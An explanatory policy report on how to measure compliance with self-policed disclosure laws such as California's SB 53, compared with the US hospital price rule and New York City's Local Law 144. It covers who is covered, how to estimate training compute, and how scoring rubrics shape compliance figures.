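# Measuring Compliance with AI Transparency Laws When Developers Police Their Own Disclosure

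## What self-policed disclosure is and which laws rely on it

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires an organisation to publish or file specified information. Such laws require American hospitals to post their prices and sponsors of clinical trials to report their results. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents. A disclosure mandate can be in force for years, with hundreds of documents online, without anyone knowing how many of the companies it binds comply. The documents are easy to count, but measuring the compliance rate also requires knowing how many companies should have published something, and judging whether each document contains what the law requires and whether its contents are true. The companies themselves hold much of the information needed for those judgements.

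The problem is worst under self-policed disclosure, where the organisation itself decides whether the law covers it, what to disclose and whether it has complied, with little routine outside checking. SB 53 leaves all three decisions largely to the developer.

The developer decides whether SB 53 applies to it. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which the developer can count but outsiders can only estimate. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to run their own "threshold analysis" to find out whether they are covered.

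A covered developer decides what to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must address, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The bill does not prescribe standards or methods. The company chooses them and must then follow its own choices, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

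Finally, the developer decides whether its statements are accurate. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. No official has to approve a document before it goes online.

Other mandates leave fewer decisions to the organizations they cover. Under the price rule described below, a hospital has little room to decide that it is exempt, because its status as a hospital is rarely in doubt, but it has considerable discretion over how it presents its prices. Self-policing is a matter of degree, and the decision a law leaves to the company is usually the one an outside researcher finds hardest to check.

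### Four ways a disclosure can fail

Nonpublication means that a developer fails to publish a required document or publishes it after the deadline. For example, a developer might post a safety report three weeks after releasing the model, when the report was due at release.

Strategic obscurity means publishing required information in a form or place that keeps people from finding or using it, because that suits the publisher. For example, a hospital posts its price file but adds code that keeps search engines from listing the page.

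Selective disclosure means publishing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information of the same kind. For example, a developer might report the six safety tests its model passed and omit the two it failed.

A false statement is an untrue or misleading claim in a published document. For example, a developer might write that outside experts tested a model before launch when the experts received it only afterwards.

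These failures require different evidence. To show nonpublication, a researcher needs a deadline and a list of those who had to publish. To show obscurity, the researcher can test whether people or software can find and use the document, although the test will seldom reveal the motive. Selective disclosure can't be detected from the document alone, so the researcher needs another record of what the company did and found. To show that a statement is false, the researcher needs an independent source for the fact in question. One document can fail in several ways, and a high score on one measure is little evidence of a high score on the others, since a report can be on time and easy to find but still untrue.

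### Two older mandates

The US hospital price transparency rule, in force since January 2021, requires every licensed hospital to post its prices online in two forms, according to *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule. The first is a machine-readable file, in a fixed template, that gives the list price, the discounted cash price, the price negotiated with each insurer, and the lowest and highest negotiated prices for everything the hospital provides. The second is a plain-language price list covering at least 300 services that patients can schedule in advance, such as a scan or a colonoscopy, though a hospital may offer an online price estimator instead. Since 2026 each machine-readable file must also include an attestation that its contents are true, accurate and complete "to the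 best of its knowledge and belief", and name a responsible senior official. CMS looks for violations with web-scraping software and through public complaints, and carries out at least 200 full reviews a month. It can warn a hospital, ask for a corrective plan or impose a fine. This is a lot of outside checking for a disclosure law, but some of it concerns form. CMS offers hospitals an online validator that tests a file's layout and data format, and the agency cautions that a file can meet the technical specifications and still fall short of the rule.

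New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. Before using such a tool, the employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The central figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The audit reports these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. Coverage depends on whether the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, and the employer is the one who knows how much weight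 its recruiters give to a score. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was not covered by it, a condition that researchers call null compliance.

The hospital rule applies to a known set of organisations, and the difficulty is judging what they post. Local Law 144 requires an outside auditor for the numbers, but the employer decides whether there is anything to audit.

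### The AI laws in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the laws share one template. California passed the first. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds their thresholds materially identical.

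Each of these laws requires two main public documents. A frontier AI framework sets out how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. The developer may include it in a system card, the longer report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards that many companies already publish. Other information goes only to the state, including reports of critical safety incidents such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death.

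California's AB 2013 is a separate law about training data, and the EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models.

| Law | Who is covered | What is public | What goes only to government | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heavier duties fall on "large" ones, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model (all) | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use, every three months by default (large developers) | Attorney general, who alone can sue; no routine review of published documents | $1 million per violation (large developers) | 1 January 2026 |
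| AB 2013, California | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians and released since 2022 | High-level summary of training datasets | Nothing | No named enforcer; probably the attorney general, under the Unfair Competition Law | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate (2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Framework; transparency reports; the state's list of large developers that have registered | Incidents, within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; registration details | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (large developers) | 1 January 2027 |
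| Safety Measures Act, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Framework; transparency reports; redacted yearly audit; the state's list of registered large developers | Incidents, within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; registration details | Independent auditor, yearly; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (large developers) | 1 January 2027 (registration); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) |
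| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request; for systemic-risk models, notification and serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

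All three state frontier laws require smaller developers to publish transparency reports, but the clauses that set the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold and has less than $500 million in revenue must therefore publish the reports but does not face those penalties if it fails to.

New York and Illinois will each publish the names of the large developers that have filed a registration statement, and can charge a developer $1,000 for every day that it operates without one. California has no such register. The lists give outside researchers an official starting point, but they omit developers that fail to register. New York's new office may also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties there could grow without new legislation.

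Researchers will not have access to what developers send only to government, because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The public will instead get yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

AB 2013 is the loosest of the five. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the statute doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be and has no enforcement provision of its own, which is why the table can only name a probable enforcer. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to challenge the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the district court declined to block the law while the case proceeds,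 and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, filing its opening brief in May 2026. The duty to publish has remained in force during the case.

The state laws face a larger threat from the federal government, though it has not changed their text so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override them, none of which is a statute: an executive order of December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the areas that the three frontier laws cover. One of its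 two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a statute from Congress could displace much of what the table lists for California.

The EU rules differ in kind because they direct most disclosure to the regulator, the AI Office, instead of the public. A provider of a general-purpose model must publish little beyond a summary of its training content, but the AI Office can demand technical documentation and run its own evaluations of the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds safety frameworks and model reports, but developers send the full versions to the AI Office. An outside researcher may therefore see less of a developer's safety work under the EU rules than under SB 53, even though the EU regulator can see more. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026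 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties are separate from the ones in the table.

### Why legislators chose self-policing

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models, and critics objected that it would create new liability for harms. Newsom then commissioned a group of scholars to work out what the state should do instead.

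*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The industry had not settled on norms for transparency, outsiders knew little about training data, safety practices or testing before release, and the science of evaluating AI models was immature. A legislature in that position would struggle to write good technical rules. But companies understand their own systems, so the state can require them to publish what they know, against clear standards that policymakers set, and use the results when it writes later rules. The report called such measures evidence-generating policy. It combined them with verification, which included independent checks of safety claims, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after a model's release.

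Legislators adopted the argument almost word for word. SB 53's opening findings repeat the report's sentence about policies that "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices", and New York's findings closely paraphrase it. Both add that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so a mandate could bring the rest up to an existing practice.

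The speed of AI development was a further reason. A rule that names a particular test may be out of date by the time it takes effect, while a duty to describe and follow one's current method can last through several generations of models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

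California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. It protects whistleblowers and sets up incident reporting, but legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required outside audits for certain AI systems, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note (Singer was also a lead writer of the California report). The law instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins call "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. A developer may not have a financial interest in its auditor or tie the fee to the findings, but it still picks and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

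The arguments from expertise and speed are good reasons to let companies choose their methods, but much weaker reasons to let them be the only judges of their own compliance. A developer may well know best which tests a new model needs, but an outsider with the records could check whether it ran them before release. The argument from evidence also depends on checking, because if developers publish only the flattering results, legislators who use the disclosures to write the next law will be working from a skewed sample.

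By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must use whatever evidence the first year has produced to recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which developers SB 53 covers. The statute directs the department to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

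## Working out who has to disclose

Researchers need definitions of who the law covers that outsiders can verify. The compliance rate is the number of organisations that have published what the law requires, divided by the number the law covers. Researchers can estimate the first number by searching websites, but the second depends on facts that the organisations hold and interpret. A company that wrongly decides it is exempt publishes nothing, and if researchers accept its judgement, they leave it out of the second number too. If every company that preferred not to publish decided it was exempt, and researchers accepted this, the measured compliance rate would be 100%.

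### The Local Law 144 study

New York City's law on hiring software provides the clearest example of the problem. It requires employers to provide a bias audit report and a notice telling applicants that software will help to assess them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) organised 155 student investigators at Cornell University to look for both documents.

The researchers started from 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They added some from other lists, removed businesses far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the resulting 511. Students had an hour's training each and then spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, as a determined job seeker might. The searches ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers told students to record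 anything that might be relevant, and removed the false hits themselves. Only 31% of the records students marked as possible audit reports were audit reports.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs open | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without New York jobs open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The students did not apply for jobs, so these counts leave out any notices that employers send only to applicants. The 5% figure may well be higher than a sample of ordinary employers would give, because the researchers deliberately added 14 employers that a pilot search had already found posting audits. If all 14 stayed on the list of 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. The sample also leans towards the professional jobs that Cornell graduates take.

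Of the 20 employers that posted at least one of the documents, 11, or just over half, posted both. This fraction is useful because most employers that post one of the documents have accepted that the law applies to them, so calculating it doesn't require a separate estimate of how many employers the law covers. It provides no information about the 371 employers that posted neither.

### What a missing report means

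The city's rules give three ways in which software can "substantially" assist or replace human discretion and so fall under the law. The employer relies on the software's score alone, or gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. Two employers can therefore use an identical tool and have different legal duties, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

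- The employer uses no such software.
- It uses the software but has decided that the law does not cover it, rightly or wrongly.
- It uses the software and has never heard of the law.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has had an audit done and is withholding the results to limit its legal risk.
- It has had an audit done and sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
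- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outside observer cannot tell an employer that doesn't use the software, and so has done nothing wrong, from one that has broken the law by withholding a finished audit of a covered tool. Null compliance therefore describes what the public knows about an employer, which is in fact either complying or not. The researchers think a study of this kind can report how many employers visibly comply but not a rate of non-compliance.

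There is some evidence about why the search found no audit reports for these employers. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that took part in the study, emailed them twice and received 26 replies. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Of the other three, two supplied audit reports that the search had missed, so at least a few of the missing reports existed but were hard to find. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs in order to comply, which can lawfully leave an employer with nothing to post. Several auditors also told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it.

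### Putting bounds on the rate

A researcher who doesn't know the denominator can still work out what the compliance rate would be under different assumptions. Suppose the law covers a share *s* of the 267 employers with New York jobs, and that all 14 that posted an audit are among them. The compliance rate is then:

14 / (267 × *s*)

If the law covers all 267 employers, 5% complied. If it covers half of them, the rate is 10%, and if it covers a quarter, the rate is 21%. The share covered, *s*, cannot be lower than 14/267, or about 5%, at which point every covered employer complied. The search result is therefore consistent with anything from almost universal violation to perfect compliance. Searching ten times as many websites would not have narrowed this range, because the uncertainty is about *s*, not the count.

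The survey supports only a weak estimate of *s*. Three of 26 employers, or 12%, said the law applied to them in some way. If the same share held for the 267, about 31 would be covered and the compliance rate would be 45%. But few employers replied, those that did may be unusual, and the 23 denials are the same private judgements that an outside study is meant to check.

Voluntary posting causes a further problem, because the formula assumes that every employer that posted an audit had to. Wright and colleagues give several reasons why a company might post one without being obliged to: caution about an unclear law, a wish to look better than competitors, or a sales pitch from an auditor. One employer in their study published an audit report under a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. If *v* of the 14 were not covered, the rate becomes:

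(14 − *v*) / (267 × *s*)

If half the employers are covered, four voluntary posters lower compliance from 10% to 7%. If all 14 posted voluntarily, compliance is zero, so 5% is not a lower bound. Any reports that the students missed would raise the rate. The study therefore supports a count of 14 and a range of possible compliance rates. The "5% compliance" figure assumes that every employer is covered (*s* = 1) and that none posted voluntarily (*v* = 0).

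### Rebuilding the denominator from outside

The best denominator is a list that someone else already keeps for another purpose. States license hospitals, so researchers studying the price rule know how many hospitals should post prices. Researchers can use registers of clinical trials in a similar way for medical research. Registers that rely on companies to sign up, such as the planned New York and Illinois lists of large AI developers, are weaker because they miss any company that wrongly believes it is exempt.

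The US federal government briefly had a stronger arrangement for AI. From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, the same threshold as SB 53 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also imposed reporting duties on cloud companies that hosted very large computing clusters. With reports from both groups, officials could have noticed a developer that had left itself out.

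Where no register exists, suppliers may know who uses a product. Most employers lease their hiring software, so a vendor's customer list, or the customers it names in its marketing, can be used to identify companies that have the tool. This gives only an upper limit on the number covered by the law, because coverage also depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool's score. Job adverts can rule out some employers. The Cornell study used them to separate the 267 employers hiring in New York from the 124 that were not.

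Surveys can fill some of the gap if they ask about facts instead of legal conclusions. A survey that asks "Does this law apply to you?" is likely to get the answer that 23 employers gave. If it asks "Does software rank your applicants, and does any other criterion count for more?", the researcher can apply the legal test independently, though a cautious company may decline to answer. Interviews with auditors and former staff can show that a type of violation occurs, but not how common it is.

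Internal records can show whether an employer has to disclose, but researchers cannot obtain them by subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Under Local Law 144, even the city's enforcement agency could not start investigations on its own and relied on complaints, which applicants could hardly make about software they didn't know an employer was using. Wright and colleagues propose writing the law to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring that all audits go to one public repository. An outsider who knew which tool an employer had would then know whether the employer needed an audit.

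### Testing whether a model passed 10^26 operations

To calculate compliance rates under SB 53, a researcher needs a list of the developers that must publish safety frameworks and a list of the models that need transparency reports. According to the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company with one model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, but its models below the threshold still need no transparency report.

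Few developers publish the total. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation of 41 openly released models and model groups and found that the documentation for only two gave the compute used for final training in enough detail to meet their criterion. Outsiders have three ways to estimate the total.

The most direct uses the size of the model and the amount of data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

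operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of active parameters, the adjustable values the model uses for each piece of text, and *T* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, processed in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The method suits open models well because anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, and 37 of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit gave the size of the training data.

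The same formula can be used to estimate how much training data a model would need to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Dividing 10^26 by 6 × 104 billion gives about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. Unless Moonshot used that much data, initial training alone did not reach the threshold. The compute for reinforcement learning has to be added, and reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must first generate the text, and a reference copy may have to evaluate it, before the developer trains on it. Counting two operations per parameter for each of the earlier steps and six for training gives roughly 10*N* operations per generated token, but outsiders rarely know how many tokens a developer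 generated.

For closed models, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would pass the 10^26 threshold in 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, used training time, available hardware and public statements from xAI and Elon Musk to estimate that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That estimate would have to be nearly five times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

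When neither the data nor the hardware is known, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a benchmark estimate between about 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 is too imprecise to show whether a model is covered. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, falls in that range. So does the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI based on a looser comparison with other models and labels speculative.

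Performance is becoming a poorer guide to training compute as training methods change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that newer forms of reinforcement learning can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the initial training compute. A company's flagship can therefore outperform its predecessor despite using less compute. The article also raises the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a developer close to the threshold could reasonably include or exclude that compute.

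The uncertainty shows in published accounts of the law, which disagree on whether any model meets its threshold. An explainer from Brookings, a think tank, puts the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, so that no model meets it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought a few models already exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. The Brookings statement is hard to reconcile with the evidence on Grok-3, a model released in February 2025, months before California passed the law.

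Since then the number has probably grown quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios. Even an exact count of that kind would not match the number of transparency reports SB 53 requires, because it would count a model and its later variants once, while the law requires a new report for each "substantially modified" version. The law leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

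### Testing revenue and sorting the companies

The $500 million test for large developers counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Listed companies report their revenue in their accounts. For private companies, researchers depend on press reports, which usually give a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate can differ greatly from its revenue for the preceding calendar year, but the difference often doesn't change whether the company meets the test. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the start of 2026, after tenfold growth in 2025. Its run rate at the start of 2025, about $900 million, was already above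 the threshold.

Affiliates are harder to identify. The law defines them by control, so SpaceX's revenue can count towards the total for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The law firm Steptoe warns that affiliates may also include major investors. Whether a start-up with little revenue and a rich backer is a large developer could therefore depend on whether the backer's shares and contractual rights amount to control, and those contracts are usually private.

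The compute evidence for the biggest developers is strong even where estimates for single models are weak. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. It puts Anthropic at a million or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. A tenth of xAI's chips, again running at 40% of their peak, would reach 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. This capacity does not prove that a company did a training run this large, but it would be strange if a leading developer had not done one.

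| Company | Revenue above $500 million | Evidence on compute | Covered as a large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Has published a framework for SB 53 | Yes, by its own account |
| xAI | Yes, with SpaceX | Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Estimate for GPT-4.5 is near the line; very large capacity | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No estimate for recent Gemini models; more AI chips than any other company | Almost certainly |
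| Meta | Yes | Largest estimated model at 5.2 × 10^25; large capacity since | Very likely |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Scale of their own training little known | Arguable |
| Nvidia | Yes | Largest estimated model at 1.8 × 10^25 | Arguable |
| Moonshot AI | Unclear | Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens | Arguable, probably not |
| Cohere, Magic | Unclear | No model on Epoch AI's 2025 list of those above 10^25 | Probably not |

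The evidence in the table varies in age. Anthropic has described itself as one of the frontier developers to which the law applies, which settles its status. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it in 2026 as the largest known training run. But Epoch AI has limited data on closed models released since early 2025, so the estimates for Meta and Nvidia may not include much larger recent runs.

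Voluntary publication complicates the AI count as it did the New York one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, including Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. Dividing twelve by that estimate gives an impossible compliance rate of 150% to 240%, because the twelve include companies that SB 53 does not cover.

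A better method is to fix the list of companies before looking for their documents, and to report the range of possible compliance rates. Suppose the five companies at the top of the table all publish adequate frameworks, and only one of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia does. If the law covers all eight, compliance is 6/8, or 75%. If it covers the five and the two that did not publish, but not the one that did, compliance is 5/7, or 71%. If it covers neither of the two that did not publish, compliance is 100%. The range is far narrower than for Local Law 144 because most of these companies are clearly covered.

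### Models that never leave the company

The methods above work best for models that the public can use. A model that a company keeps for its own staff has no release date, no public benchmark scores and no parameters that outsiders can count, and Epoch AI's projections leave out models that no one has publicly revealed. Such models matter because a developer may use its most capable system internally for months, to write code or do research, for instance, before releasing anything.

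SB 53 treats internal models differently from released ones. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A purely internal model therefore needs no public report, however powerful it is, and the lack of one on a company's website does not indicate a violation. A large developer must still cover internal use in its framework and in the confidential summaries it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services.

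For a company already on the list, a hidden model does not change the denominator for frameworks. A company whose first frontier model is internal is harder to identify. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so its legal status can depend on a plan that only its staff have seen. Outsiders may notice large purchases of chips or computing time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks computing capacity, but only for five leading developers, and capacity figures do not separate one long training run from many small experiments or from serving customers. Rahman describes training across several sites as increasingly feasible, which would make a run harder to spot from the size of any single data centre.

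*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no independent technical mechanism yet exists to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run or reported its compute accurately. State officials are better placed than researchers to work out who has to disclose, because the Office of Emergency Services knows which companies have sent it summaries of internal risk. It could compare those companies with outside estimates of which ones have enough chips and revenue to be covered, and could reasonably start by questioning any that appear only in the estimates.

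## Turning the law into a checklist and a score

Once assessors know who has to disclose, they must decide what counts as complying. They use a rubric, a list of questions that they answer for every disclosure, and different rubrics can give very different results for the same law. In February 2023, a campaign group reported that 24.5% of the American hospitals it had reviewed complied fully with the price transparency rule. In the same month, the regulator, CMS, reported that 70% of hospitals had met its criteria in 2022.

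### Writing the questions

One sentence of a statute often contains several duties, so the assessor starts by splitting the text into questions that each have a single answer. Some questions are about whether the organisation has published the document, others are about whether the document addresses each subject on the law's list, and the rest are about whether it contains enough detail for an outsider to check it.

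| Question about | Hospital price rule | Safety framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the hospital's website have a machine-readable price file? | Has the developer published a framework? |
| Topic | Does the file include negotiated prices? | Does the framework describe how the developer uses third parties? |
| Detail | Does each negotiated price name the insurer and the plan? | Could an outsider tell afterwards whether the third party did the work? |

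Existence questions are quick to answer and seldom disputed. Detail questions reveal more but invite argument, because laws often name a topic without specifying how much a company must write about it. An assessor who gives credit for any mention will pass uninformative documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring of AI companies led from Stanford University, had this problem. Its early editions gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, replaced that question with one that asks which capabilities the company specifically optimised in the later stages of training.

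Each question in the index has a short definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a disclosure that would earn it, so a second person can repeat the scoring. A checklist for a law also needs to cite the clause behind each question, state any condition attached to the duty, and allow a "cannot tell" answer when missing information could be lawful. Questions that go beyond the statute may be worth asking, but the assessor should score them separately so that nobody mistakes a failure to meet the assessor's standard for a breach of the law.

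Following a regulator's wording literally can also give odd results. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for choosing language models for German public offices, turned the EU's documentation form for general-purpose models into a rubric with 0 points for no information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear information. The form's items include a published hash (a digital fingerprint that shows a file is authentic). On a literal reading, some ways of releasing a model would fail such items however well the developer documented the model. The team gave full marks where the context made the answer plain, and accepted that nearly every model would then score close to the maximum. That suits a comparison between models, but a compliance audit would also have to report the literal answer.

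### Why the two hospital figures differ

PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a non-profit that campaigns for open hospital prices, reviewed 2,000 hospital websites and judged 489 fully compliant (*New Report shows more than 75% of hospitals still not complying*, 2023). CMS based its figure on 600 randomly selected hospitals. It looked for the machine-readable file and the consumer price list, and found both at 70% of hospitals in 2022, up from 27% in 2021, according to Our Weekly's *Progress check on hospital price transparency* (2023).

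The samples explain little of the difference. PatientRightsAdvocate.org concentrated on hospitals owned by the largest chains, which could have lowered its result. Its *Fifth Semi-Annual Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2023), which put full compliance at 36%, gives separate results for 20 large chains. Those chains owned 1,130 of the 2,000 hospitals, and 33% of their hospitals complied. The rate among the other 870 was 40%, so a sample without these chains would still have come out far below 70%.

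The questions explain much more. The group found a usable price file at 94% of hospitals, while CMS had found one at 82% in 2022, according to the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body. But the group also checked whether the file contained all five required types of price, whether each negotiated price named an insurer and a plan, and whether the hospital had filled in enough of the prices. If a hospital offered an online price estimator instead of a price list, the group checked that the estimator showed both negotiated and cash prices. The group counted a hospital as noncompliant if it failed any one of these checks.

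Without its completeness test, the group would have found 61% of hospitals compliant in July 2023 instead of 36%. Of the 2,000 hospitals, 1,228 clearly linked their negotiated prices to insurers and plans. The group failed 507 of these because prices were missing or significantly incomplete, which left 721 that it called compliant. The 61% figure is close to that of Turquoise Health, a price data company, which found that 65% of hospitals had published "robust" negotiated rates, as reported in Axios' *A quarter of hospitals in full compliance with transparency rule*. At the lenient end, Ji and Kong (2022), in *US Hospital Characteristics Associated With Price Transparency Regulation Compliance*, counted a hospital as compliant if it had posted any price negotiated with a private insurer.

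The American Hospital Association answered the 24.5% report by setting the group's criticisms against CMS's own guidance.

| What the group criticised | CMS guidance that the association cites |
|---|---|
| Blanks, zeros or asterisks in place of negotiated prices | Hospitals must post each type of price "as applicable" |
| "N/A" without an explanation | CMS recommends "N/A" or a similar marker where no price exists |
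| Formulas in place of dollar amounts | Hospitals may give a formula if they cannot state the price as a standard dollar amount |
| Files in obscure parts of the website | Hospitals may choose the location if there are no barriers to access |
| Files in JSON, a format meant for software, without instructions | JSON is one of the formats that CMS gives as examples |
| Files of several gigabytes | Many public data sets are large |

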